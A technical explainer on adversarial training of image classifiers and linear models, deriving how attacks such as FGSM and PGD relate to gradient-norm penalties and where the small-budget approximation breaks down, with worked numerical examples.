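# Adversarial training as a gradient-norm penalty: where the small-budget approximation holds and where it fails

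## Adversarial training, the attack budget and the penalty it implies

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not change the model's answer. At each training step, a search procedure looks for the change that increases the loss most within a fixed size limit, and the model then learns from the changed input. When the limit is small, this is approximately ordinary training with an added penalty on how steeply the loss rises as the input changes. The approximation is first-order, so it is reliable only where the loss is close to linear over the allowed changes.

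Researchers call the harmful inputs adversarial examples. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, trace the term to work on deep networks from around 2014, but researchers were already fooling linear spam filters in 2004 by editing the body of an e-mail. Deep networks could be fooled with much smaller edits. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, by moving pixel values up or down by 0.007. That is roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can store, and too small for a person looking at the picture to notice.

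### The attacker's problem

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters $\theta$ by gradient descent to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, where $x$ is the input (for an image, a list of $d$ pixel values) and $y$ is the correct label. An attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and replaces $x$ with $x+\delta$, choosing $\delta$ to raise the same loss. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the maximum size of $\delta$.

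The size of $\delta$ depends on the norm used to measure it. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an $\ell_\infty$ attacker may alter every value by up to $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, so an $\ell_2$ attacker can make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many. The same $\varepsilon$ therefore allows very different perturbations under the two norms. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) gives $\ell_\infty$ with $\varepsilon = 4/255$ as the standard benchmark for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a perturbation that moves all 150,528 values by 4/255 has an $\ell_2$ length of about 6.1. A budget that looks small to the eye may therefore still be too large for a Taylor expansion to be accurate.

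Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and training into one objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack on one input, and the outer minimisation is training. Removing the inner maximisation leaves ordinary training. The objective is attractive because a low enough inner maximum guarantees that no permitted change to that input fools the network, whatever method the attacker uses.

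The trouble is that the inner maximum has no formula for a deep network, so training has to make do with a search. The cheapest search is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, by running backpropagation all the way to the pixels, and moves each pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

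$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

FGSM is a single-step attack, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that its design goal was speed and not optimality. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the multi-step version. It takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient at each new point, and after each step applies a projection $\Pi$ back into the budget (under $\ell_\infty$, this just means clipping each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value):

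$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Each step of the search requires another input gradient. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) attributes all the extra computation in adversarial training to this search, which is a large part of why researchers care whether a penalty could replace it.

The loss that PGD reaches is a reasonable stand-in for the true maximum, which makes it the natural benchmark for the penalty. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They could not rule out isolated higher maxima that gradient methods miss.

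### From the attack to the penalty

Hold $\theta$ fixed and write $g = \nabla_x L$ for the input gradient at $x$. If the loss is twice differentiable, Taylor's theorem gives

$$L(x+\delta) = L(x) + g\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H(z)\,\delta$$

where $H$ is the input curvature, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, and $z$ is some point on the segment between $x$ and $x+\delta$. Now drop the last term. $L(x)$ does not depend on $\delta$, so the attacker only has to make $g\cdot\delta$ as large as possible within the budget, and this problem does have a formula.

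Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget each $|\delta_i|$ is at most $\varepsilon$, so

$$g\cdot\delta = \sum_i g_i\delta_i \;\le\; \sum_i |g_i|\,|\delta_i| \;\le\; \varepsilon\sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon\|g\|_1$$

and the attacker reaches this ceiling by setting $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. That is FGSM. So FGSM is a crude attack on the real loss but the exact optimum for the linearised one.

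Under an $\ell_2$ budget, $g\cdot\delta$ equals $\|g\|_2\|\delta\|_2$ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The attacker maximizes this by pointing $\delta$ along the gradient, $\delta = \varepsilon g/\|g\|_2$, which yields $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$.

Both answers have the form $\varepsilon$ times a norm of $g$, but in the $\ell_\infty$ case it is not the norm that measures the attack. The general name is the dual norm, $\|g\|_* = \max_{\|u\|\le 1} g\cdot u$: the most that a perturbation of size one can gain. The dual of $\ell_\infty$ is $\ell_1$, and $\ell_2$ is its own dual. With this notation,

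$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; L(x) + \varepsilon\|g\|_*$$

Averaging the right-hand side over the data and minimising over $\theta$ is ordinary training plus a gradient-norm penalty with weight $\varepsilon$. It requires no search for an adversarial perturbation.

Suppose an input $x$ has three pixels, the loss at $x$ is 0.50, the input gradient is $g = (0.3, -0.4, 1.2)$ and the budget is 0.1. The $\ell_\infty$ attacker chooses $\delta = (0.1, -0.1, 0.1)$, which to first order raises the loss by $0.03 + 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.19$, or 0.1 times $\|g\|_1 = 1.9$. The $\ell_2$ attacker chooses roughly $(0.023, -0.031, 0.092)$, with most of the budget on the third pixel, which to first order raises the loss by 0.13, or 0.1 times $\|g\|_2 = 1.3$. The first-order estimate of the loss after the attack is therefore 0.69 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.63 for $\ell_2$.

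Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, carried out this derivation for every $\ell_p$ norm. With $q$ defined by $1/p + 1/q = 1$, the penalty is $\varepsilon\|g\|_q$ and the optimal perturbation is

$$\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{1/(p-1)}$$

As $p$ goes to infinity, the exponent goes to zero and the attack becomes FGSM. Lyu and colleagues disliked that case because an $\ell_1$ penalty does not treat all gradient directions alike, and they ran their main tests with $p=2$. But if the penalty is meant to match a given attack, the attack's norm determines the penalty's norm.

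The weight on the penalty depends on how the training loss combines clean and attacked inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the clean loss and the attacked loss in equal parts. Substituting the first-order expansion into that average gives $L + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\|g\|_*$, which Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) state as a proposition in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Training on attacked inputs alone gives a weight of $\varepsilon$ instead, so confusing the two losses when comparing a penalty weight with an attack budget introduces a factor-of-two error.

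### How small the budget has to be

The dropped term sets the error. Let $K$ be the largest value of $|u^\top H(z)\,u|$ over all points $z$ within the budget and all perturbations $u$ of size one in the attack's norm. Then the true loss and its linear stand-in differ by at most $K\varepsilon^2/2$ at every permitted $\delta$, and two functions that stay that close everywhere have maxima that close as well:

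$$\Big|\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \varepsilon\|g\|_*\Big| \;\le\; \tfrac12 K\varepsilon^2$$

The approximation is good when this error is small relative to the penalty. Their ratio is $K\varepsilon/(2\|g\|_*)$, so $\varepsilon$ must be much smaller than $2\|g\|_*/K$. That quantity depends on the network and the input, so a budget of 4/255 can be small enough for one network and too large for another.

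In the three-pixel example, suppose the loss is exactly quadratic, with curvature 4 along each pixel and no interaction between pixels. For an $\ell_2$ perturbation of size one, the curvature $K$ is 4. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of size one can move all three pixels by one, so its $K$ is 12. The critical ratio $2\|g\|_*/K$ is therefore 0.65 for $\ell_2$ and about 0.32 for $\ell_\infty$. At a budget of 0.1, the penalty estimates the $\ell_2$ attacker's gain as 0.13, compared with a true gain of 0.15, and the $\ell_\infty$ attacker's gain as 0.19, compared with 0.25. At a budget of 0.3, the true $\ell_\infty$ gain is 1.11, and the penalty's estimate of 0.57 is just over half of it.

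Two things about the ratio are easy to miss. It is a sufficient condition, since $K$ is a worst case over the whole ball and the loss may be much straighter in the direction that the attacker actually takes. So a budget above $2\|g\|_*/K$ removes the guarantee without proving that the penalty fails. And the ratio moves during training. The penalty works by shrinking $\|g\|_*$, which is the numerator, so unless the curvature falls along with the gradient, a budget that passed the test at the start can fail it later. (There is also a gap between a close match in the loss and a close match in the parameter update, which depends on how $g$ changes with $\theta$.)

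Many networks use the ReLU activation, whose second derivative is zero except at the kink, where it is undefined, so $K$ is not useful for them. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, instead use $\omega(\varepsilon)$, the largest amount by which the loss exceeds its linear expansion for any perturbation within the budget. This quantity is defined even when the loss has no second derivatives, and for a smooth loss it is at most $K\varepsilon^2/2$.

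They use it to bound the distance to the nearest misclassified input. Take as the loss the best wrong class's score minus the right class's score, so that an answer is correct while the loss is below zero. No perturbation of size up to $\varepsilon$ can then cause an error as long as

$$\frac{-L(x) - \omega(\varepsilon)}{\|g\|_*} \ge \varepsilon$$

Small gradients alone do not make a network robust. If a network shrinks its gradients by scaling down all its scores together, the margin $-L(x)$ shrinks in proportion and robustness does not improve. If $\omega(\varepsilon)$ is large, a misclassified image can be very close to one where the gradient is nearly zero. Gradient-based attacks will then have difficulty finding the misclassified image, and the network will look more robust than it is.

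Researchers disagree about how large the neglected terms are in practice. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues concede that higher-order terms could dominate at finite budgets but conclude from their experiments that the first-order term dominates. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) argues that neither input-gradient penalties nor single-step training can in general protect against iterative attacks. Mądry and colleagues found that larger adversarial perturbations correlated less with the gradient direction, and some even had a negative inner product with the gradient, which a linear approximation cannot explain. These findings need not contradict each other, because the claim about protection "in general" covers budgets far above the critical ratio, while an experiment at a modest budget may be well below it.

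### Random noise is a much weaker opponent

It might seem that adding random noise to the inputs would do the same job more cheaply. It doesn't, and the expansion shows why. Let $\xi$ be noise with zero mean and variance $\eta^2$ in each coordinate, independent across coordinates. Averaging the Taylor expansion over the noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,[L(x+\xi)] \approx L(x) + g\cdot\mathbb{E}[\xi] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,[\xi^\top H\xi] = L(x) + \tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H$$

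The first-order term vanishes because noise lowers the loss as often as it raises it. The leading effect of noise is therefore of order $\eta^2$, whereas an attacker's is of order $\varepsilon$.

*Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) derives the effect of input noise for networks with a squared-error loss. The noise adds a term containing first and second derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. At the minimum, the second derivatives vanish to order $\eta^2$, leaving a penalty on the squared first derivatives. Noise therefore also implies a gradient penalty, but it applies to the gradients of the outputs rather than the loss, and its weight shrinks much faster than the adversarial penalty's as the perturbations get smaller.

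In the three-pixel example, randomly shifting each pixel by plus or minus 0.1 raises the loss by 0.06 on average, while the $\ell_\infty$ attack raises it by 0.25, about four times as much. At a size of 0.01, the increases are 0.0006 and 0.0196, a factor of more than thirty. High dimension widens the gap. With random signs, the linear term $g\cdot\xi$ has a typical size of $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$, while the attack makes it $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$. If the gradient's entries are of similar magnitude, the attack's term is $\sqrt{d}$ times larger, or nearly 400 times for the ImageNet picture above. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, describes the same effect as many small coordinate changes adding coherently until they exceed the classifier's margin.

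Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training with random noise on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on pixel values between 0 and 1. A network with no defence misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. The error rate was 86.2% after training with random shifts of $\pm\varepsilon$ on each pixel, 90.4% after training with uniform noise between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and 17.9% after adversarial training. The 17.9% figure overstates how well the defence works, because the test used the same single-step attack as the training, but noise still gave almost no protection against that attack.

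### An older penalty, and the difference a square makes

The penalty predates the attack by more than two decades. In *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, Drucker and Le Cun (1991) wanted small changes in a network's input to cause only small changes in its output. They hoped to improve accuracy on unseen characters and were not considering attackers. Their method adds a term built from the network's derivatives with respect to its input. It is called double backpropagation because one backward pass produces the input gradient and another differentiates the penalty on that gradient with respect to the parameters. Drucker and Le Cun (1992) developed the method further in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*.

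Double backpropagation is nearly the same as training against $\ell_2$ attacks, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. However, double backpropagation penalizes the square of the input gradient's norm, as Flake and Pearlmutter describe in *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights*, whereas a hard attack budget implies a penalty on the norm itself.

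The squared gradient-norm penalty corresponds to a different attacker. Instead of imposing a hard limit, Finlay and Oberman let the attacker use a perturbation of any size $s$ but subtract $s^2/(2\lambda)$ from its gain. To first order, the net gain is $s\|g\|_* - s^2/(2\lambda)$, which peaks at $s = \lambda\|g\|_*$ with the value $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|g\|_*^2$, the squared penalty. If the curvature is at most $K$ and $\lambda K < 1$, the weight $\lambda$ grows to at most $\lambda/(1-\lambda K)$. Once $\lambda K$ reaches 1, the subtracted term may no longer limit the gain, and the bound fails.

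The two penalties weight training images differently. Suppose one image has gradient norm 2 and another has norm 0.1. Under the plain norm, lowering either by 0.1 reduces the penalty by $0.1\varepsilon$. Under the squared norm, lowering the first from 2 to 1.9 reduces the penalty by $0.195\lambda$, about 39 times the $0.005\lambda$ reduction from lowering the second to zero. The squared penalty therefore acts mostly on the images with the largest gradients. It is equivalent to giving each image its own attack budget, $\lambda\|g\|_*$, which shrinks as the gradient does, so a value of $\lambda$ that suits one network does not convert to a fixed $\varepsilon$ for another.

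## Linear models, where the effect can be computed exactly

For a linear model, the inner maximisation has a closed-form solution, so the first-order penalty can be compared with the exact adversarial loss rather than with the loss PGD reaches. Even in this simple setting, the penalty fails on examples the model already fits, though it tracks adversarial training well while the model still makes errors.

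### Squared loss

A linear regression model predicts $w\cdot x$ for an input $x$. Write $r = w\cdot x - y$ for the residual and take $\tfrac12 r^2$ as the loss, so that the input gradient is $g = r\,w$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the residual to $r + w\cdot\delta$. By the definition of the dual norm, $w\cdot\delta$ can take any value from $-\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ to $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, and the attacker does best by pushing the residual further from zero:

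$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\tfrac12(r+w\cdot\delta)^2 = \tfrac12\big(|r|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2 = \tfrac12 r^2 + \varepsilon|r|\,\|w\|_* + \tfrac12\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2$$

The right-hand side is the sum of the clean loss, the first-order penalty $\varepsilon\|g\|_*$, and a second-order term. There are no further terms because the third and higher derivatives of a quadratic are zero. The curvature constant $K$ is $\|w\|_*^2$ here, so the general error bound $\tfrac12K\varepsilon^2$ holds with equality.

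When $r = 1$ and $\|w\|_* = 2$, the clean loss is 0.50. At a budget of 0.1, the penalty adds 0.20 and the second-order term adds 0.02, so the first-order value is 0.70 and the exact value is 0.72. At a budget of 1, the penalty and the second-order term each add 2.0, so the first-order value is 2.5 and the exact value is 4.5.

The critical ratio $2\|g\|_*/K$ equals $2|r|/\|w\|_*$, so the better the model fits an example, the smaller the budget must be for the penalty to stay accurate. With $r = 0.01$ and the same weights, a budget of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.002 and a second-order term of 0.02, ten times as large. At $r = 0$ the input gradient is zero, so the penalty disappears and FGSM leaves the input unchanged, although an attack in either direction along the weights raises the loss by $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2$.

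*SOAR* (Ma, Faghri and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a linear model that has zero clean loss but a substantial loss under attack. The inputs have $d$ coordinates, but the data vary only along the first, and the correct answer depends only on that one. Gradient descent starts from random weights with standard deviation $\sigma$. It learns the first weight perfectly, which brings the clean loss to zero, and leaves the others at their initial values because the gradient for them is zero. An attacker who shifts every unused coordinate by $\varepsilon$, matching the sign of its weight, raises the expected loss to the order of $\varepsilon^2 d^2\sigma^2$. With a thousand coordinates, $\sigma = 0.1$ and a budget of 0.01, the expected loss is about 0.3.

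The first-order penalty would shrink those leftover weights only while the residual $r$ is nonzero. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, it pulls each weight towards zero with a force of $\varepsilon|r|$, which fades as the fit improves, so any weight that remains when the residual reaches zero stays. The second-order term pulls with a force of $\varepsilon^2\|w\|_1$, which doesn't depend on the residual.

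### Choosing among perfect fits

A model with more weights than data points can usually fit the data exactly in infinitely many ways, called interpolating solutions. Each has zero clean loss and zero first-order penalty, and neither quantity can be negative, so every interpolating solution minimises the penalised objective at every budget. The exact adversarial loss also contains $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2$, so among these solutions it is lower for those with smaller $\|w\|_*$.

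That makes the minimum-norm interpolating solution the best of the perfect fits. Whether it is the best of all weight vectors depends on the budget, and Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, found the exact threshold. Stack the $n$ inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$, which must have full row rank, and the targets in a vector $y$. The minimum-norm interpolating solution minimises the adversarial loss if and only if

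$$0 < \varepsilon \le \bar\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n\,\|\hat\alpha\|_\infty}, \qquad \hat\alpha = \arg\max_{\|X^\top\alpha\|\le 1}\alpha\cdot y$$

If the model may miss example $i$ by a small amount $t$ in the favourable direction, the smallest achievable norm falls from $N$ to $N - |\hat\alpha_i|t$. This miss raises the average first-order penalty by $\varepsilon N t/n$, since one example in $n$ now has a residual, and lowers the second-order term by $\varepsilon^2 N|\hat\alpha_i|t$. The change in clean loss is of order $t^2$ and too small to matter. So the perfect fit is worth keeping as long as $\varepsilon|\hat\alpha_i| \le 1/n$ for every example, which recovers the threshold.

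The first-order penalty therefore matters at a perfect fit, even though its value there is zero. Its kink at zero residual keeps the model at a perfect fit, while the second-order term selects the perfect-fit solution with the smallest norm. Ridge regression, which adds $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$ to the squared error, has no such kink, so it gives up some fit at any positive $\lambda$ and reaches the minimum-norm solution only as $\lambda$ approaches zero. In a simulation with 60 data points and 200 features, Ribeiro and colleagues found that as they weakened the regularisation, the training error of ridge regression fell gradually, while that of adversarial training dropped abruptly to zero at $\bar\varepsilon$.

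At the other end, a large enough budget makes it best to ignore the input altogether. The zero solution $w = 0$ minimises the adversarial loss if and only if

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{\|X^\top y\|}{\|y\|_1}$$

Here the first-order penalty creates the minimum at $w = 0$, because near zero the residuals are large and the second-order term is quadratic in the small weights. Without the second-order term, however, that minimum is only local if the model has enough weights to interpolate, since a perfect fit brings the objective to zero whatever the budget. The exact loss is convex in $w$, so any local minimum is also global, but dropping the second-order term can destroy that convexity.

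An example with two data points illustrates all of this. Let the inputs be $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, the targets 2 and 1, and the attack $\ell_\infty$. The perfect fits are $w = (2,1,c)$ for any $c$. The penalised objective is zero for all of them, including $c = 100$, where an attacker who changes the third feature by 0.1 shifts the prediction by 10. Adversarial training sets $c = 0$ at any positive budget. Both dual variables are 1, so $\bar\varepsilon = 1/2$, and $w = 0$ becomes optimal at $\varepsilon = 2/3$. Between these thresholds, the weight on the second feature is zero. The solution jumps from $(2,1,0)$ to $(1,0,0)$ at a budget of 0.5, shrinks to about $(0.38,0,0)$ by 0.6, and reaches zero at 2/3.

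A higher threshold $\bar\varepsilon$ also gives a tighter bound on the effect of attacks on new data. Ribeiro and colleagues bound the gap between attacked and clean test error (both as root mean squares) by a multiple of $\varepsilon_{\text{test}}/\bar\varepsilon$. In their experiments, $\bar\varepsilon$ grew relative to the size of the inputs as they added features. This argument requires the norm that the solution minimizes to match the attack. For a minimum-$\ell_2$-norm solution under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, their bound grows with the square root of the number of features.

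### When adversarial training is Lasso or ridge regression

Between the thresholds, adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ attack often resembles Lasso, which adds $\lambda\|w\|_1$ to the squared error, and with an $\ell_2$ attack it often resembles ridge regression. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, Ribeiro and colleagues traced how the fitted coefficients changed with the regularisation. The curves for Lasso and $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training were almost indistinguishable.

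The reason is easiest to see when the targets are positive, each feature has mean zero, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its target. Every $|r_i|$ is then $y_i - w\cdot x_i$, and because the features average to zero, the mean of $|r_i|$ is the mean target $\bar y$. The first-order penalty becomes $\varepsilon\bar y\|w\|_*$, a plain penalty on the weights. With the second-order term added, the total penalty still increases with $\|w\|_*$, so Lasso or ridge regression has the same solution for some $\lambda$, though there is no general formula for that $\lambda$.

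Good values of $\lambda$ for Lasso grow with the noise in the targets, which the user rarely knows. In adversarial training, the weight on the norm is $\varepsilon$ times the average residual, so it rises automatically when the targets are noisier. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that an $\ell_\infty$ budget proportional to $\sqrt{(\log p)/n}$, where $p$ is the number of features, gives a prediction-error bound of the same order as a well-tuned Lasso without any estimate of the noise. For large $n$, that budget exceeds $\bar\varepsilon$, so the model does not interpolate. On wheat-genetics data, a budget they chose by similar reasoning did about as well as Lasso tuned by cross-validation.

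### Logistic loss and the examples that look safe

For classification with labels $y = \pm1$, write $m = y\,w\cdot x$ for the margin, which is positive when the model is right. The logistic loss is $\mathrm{softplus}(-m)$, where $\mathrm{softplus}(a) = \ln(1+e^a)$. An attacker can lower the margin by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, and the loss only rises as the margin falls, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L = \mathrm{softplus}\big(-m+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)$$

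The slope of the softplus at $-m$ is $\sigma(-m) = 1/(1+e^{m})$, the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. The first-order value is therefore $\mathrm{softplus}(-m) + \sigma(-m)\,\varepsilon\|w\|_*$.

Suppose $m = 10$ and $\varepsilon\|w\|_* = 12$. The clean loss and the magnitude of its slope are both about 0.000045, so the first-order estimate of the adversarial loss is about 0.0006. The attack reduces the margin from 10 to $-2$, so the model misclassifies the example. The exact loss is $\mathrm{softplus}(2)$, or about 2.13, which is about 3,600 times the estimate.

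A second-order expansion is also inaccurate in this case. Ma and colleagues show that for logistic regression the gradient term has the factor $\sigma(-m)$ and the curvature term has the factor $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$, so both terms are close to zero when the model is confident and right. In the example, the second-order value is about 0.004. The expansion uses the slope and curvature at a margin of 10, where the loss is nearly flat, so it misses the rise in loss that begins near a margin of zero.

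The first-order penalty is almost exact, however, for examples that the model confidently misclassifies. At $m = -10$ with the same attack, the first-order and exact values are both 22.0, because the loss is nearly linear over that range. The penalty is therefore large for examples that the model already gets wrong and very small for correctly classified examples that an attacker could flip.

When the margin stays large and positive under attack, the softplus is close to an exponential, and the exact loss is about $e^s/(1+s)$ times the first-order estimate, where $s = \varepsilon\|w\|_*$ is the amount by which the attack reduces the margin. The exact loss is half a percent above the estimate at $s = 0.1$, 36% above it at $s = 1$, and five times as large at $s = 3$. The approximation therefore requires $s$ to be small, not just $\varepsilon$. Multiplying all the weights by ten leaves the model's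 classifications unchanged but makes $s$ ten times larger for the same $\varepsilon$.

### The margin as a threshold

The weights do grow. If some linear model classifies all the training data correctly, ordinary logistic regression has no finite best solution, because scaling up the weights always lowers the loss further. Under attack the same thing happens up to a definite budget. Let

$$\gamma = \max_{\|w\|_*=1}\;\min_i\; y_i\,w\cdot x_i$$

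The threshold $\gamma$ is the data's margin in the attack's norm, which is the distance from the best separating boundary to the nearest example. If $\varepsilon < \gamma$, some direction of $w$ keeps $y_i\,w\cdot x_i - \varepsilon\|w\|_*$ positive for every example. Increasing the weights in that direction drives every attacked loss towards zero, so no finite weights attain the minimum. If $\varepsilon > \gamma$, every direction leaves at least one example on the wrong side after the attack. That example's loss grows without limit as the weights grow, so a finite minimiser exists. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches the norm of the average of $y_i x_i$, the minimiser is $w = 0$.

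With one feature and two examples whose values of $y_ix_i$ are 1 and 3, the margin is 1 and the average is 2. Under exact adversarial training, the weight grows without bound if the budget is below 1. The best weight is about 0.91 at a budget of 1.5, and zero at budgets of 2 or more. The first-order penalty reproduces neither threshold. On separable data, the penalised loss never has a finite minimiser. It tends to zero at every budget, because along a separating direction $\sigma(-m)$ falls exponentially while $\|w\|_*$ grows only linearly.

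Below the threshold, the weights converge in direction but not in value. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, prove that gradient descent with any constant step size on the exact $\ell_\infty$ adversarial logistic loss converges to the robust max-margin direction, the unit vector (in $\ell_2$) with the largest worst-case margin after the attack. According to Feng and Paudice, earlier work by Li and colleagues (2020) required step sizes exponentially small in the dimension.

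One of their datasets has two points, $(1/2, 1/4)$ and $(1/2, 1/2)$, with the same label and a budget of 1/4. Ordinary training converges to the direction $(0.89, 0.45)$. An attack can reduce the second feature of the first point to zero, so the robust direction is $(1, 0)$. At a large margin $m$, the penalised loss behaves like $e^{-m}(1+\varepsilon\|w\|_1)$. The factor in parentheses grows too slowly to change which direction is best in the limit, so as the norm of $w$ grows, the best direction at that norm approaches the ordinary $(0.89, 0.45)$. With long enough training, the penalty and adversarial training therefore favour different directions even at a small $\varepsilon$, because $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ does not stay small.

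Training may take a very long time to approach the robust direction. After $t$ steps, the distance to it shrinks like $\ln\ln t/\ln t$, which is still about 0.19 at a million steps. This rate is exact on the two-point dataset. A model that stops training early has small weights, and for such a model the penalty may be a fair substitute for adversarial training.

Feng and Paudice also find that adversarial training loses a benefit of large steps. In ordinary logistic regression on separable data, a large constant step makes the loss oscillate at first and then fall steadily, and a step size matched to the training time $T$ brings the loss down to roughly $1/T^2$. For adversarial training, they construct, for each $T$, a dataset on which no constant step size gets the loss below a fixed positive level by time $T$. If training continues, the loss also increases infinitely often. The dataset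 is a single point with one useful coordinate and $16T^4$ tiny ones, each smaller than the budget. The kink in $\|w\|_1$ makes the tiny coordinates' weights repeatedly change sign, and their combined effect outweighs that of the useful coordinate. This is a worst case whose dimension grows with $T$; on any fixed separable dataset, the loss still falls at roughly $1/t$. A gradient penalty for $\ell_\infty$ attacks contains the same $\|w\|_1$ term and therefore the same kink.

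### How far a small budget moves the solution

Where the ordinary solution is finite and the model does not fit perfectly, the picture is much kinder to the penalty. Let $\theta_0$ minimise the average clean loss, let $A$ be the matrix of second derivatives of that loss with respect to the parameters, and let $P(\theta)$ be the average of $\|g\|_*$ over the data. Adding $\varepsilon P$ to the loss and setting the new gradient to zero gives

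$$\theta_\varepsilon \approx \theta_0 - \varepsilon\,A^{-1}\nabla_\theta P(\theta_0)$$

The second-order term of the adversarial loss affects this shift only at order $\varepsilon^2$. If $A$ is invertible and $P$ is differentiable at $\theta_0$, the penalised and adversarial solutions therefore move away from $\theta_0$ in the same direction and at the same rate as $\varepsilon$ increases from zero. $A$ is not invertible when the model has more weights than data points. In that case, the solution jumps to the minimum-norm solution as soon as $\varepsilon$ is positive and stays there until $\varepsilon$ reaches $\bar\varepsilon$.

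The clean loss is flat near $\theta_0$. Retraining shifts the parameters by an amount of order $\varepsilon$ but lowers the adversarial loss by only $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\,\nabla P^\top A^{-1}\nabla P$. To first order in the budget $\varepsilon$, an ordinarily trained model therefore already has the lowest achievable adversarial loss.

### A budget shared across the data

The strongest general theorems concern a slightly different attacker, one with a single budget for the whole dataset. It may move example $i$ by a distance $s_i$, subject to

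$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_i s_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p} \le \varepsilon$$

Strictly, the attacker may also split an example and move the pieces to different places. Training against this attacker is called Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation. It minimises the worst expected loss over all data distributions within a $p$-Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ of the training data. This distance measures how far, on average, probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. As $p$ goes to infinity, the limit $\varepsilon$ applies to each example separately, which gives ordinary adversarial training.

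To first order, moving example $i$ by $s_i$ gains $\|g_i\|_* s_i$. Hölder's inequality gives the best way to divide the budget and the resulting penalty:

$$\varepsilon\Big(\frac1n\sum_i\|g_i\|_*^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q}, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

For two examples with gradient norms 2 and 0.1, the penalty is $1.05\,\varepsilon$ at $p=\infty$ (the mean norm), about $1.42\,\varepsilon$ at $p=2$ (the root mean square) and $2\,\varepsilon$ at $p=1$ (the maximum). At $p=2$, the attacker moves each example by a distance proportional to its gradient norm, which is the same allocation that a squared gradient penalty implies.

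Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, prove that the worst-case loss equals the clean loss plus this penalty, up to an error that vanishes faster than the budget, when the budget goes to zero as the data grow. One of two conditions must hold. In the first, $p = 1$, the loss is Lipschitz (its slope has an upper limit) and the true data distribution has a continuous density. In the second, the gradient changes in a controlled way,

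$$\|\nabla L(z)-\nabla L(z')\|_* \le h(z')\,\|z-z'\|^{\kappa}, \qquad 0<\kappa\le1$$

with $p \ge \kappa+1$ and a finite average of a suitable power of $h$. Here $z$ stands for the whole data point, label included, unless the setting forbids changes to the label. A loss with a cap on its second derivatives satisfies the second condition with $\kappa = 1$ for every $p \ge 2$. At a fixed budget, their bounds put the error at order $\varepsilon^{\kappa+1}$, which is $\varepsilon^2$ for such a loss.

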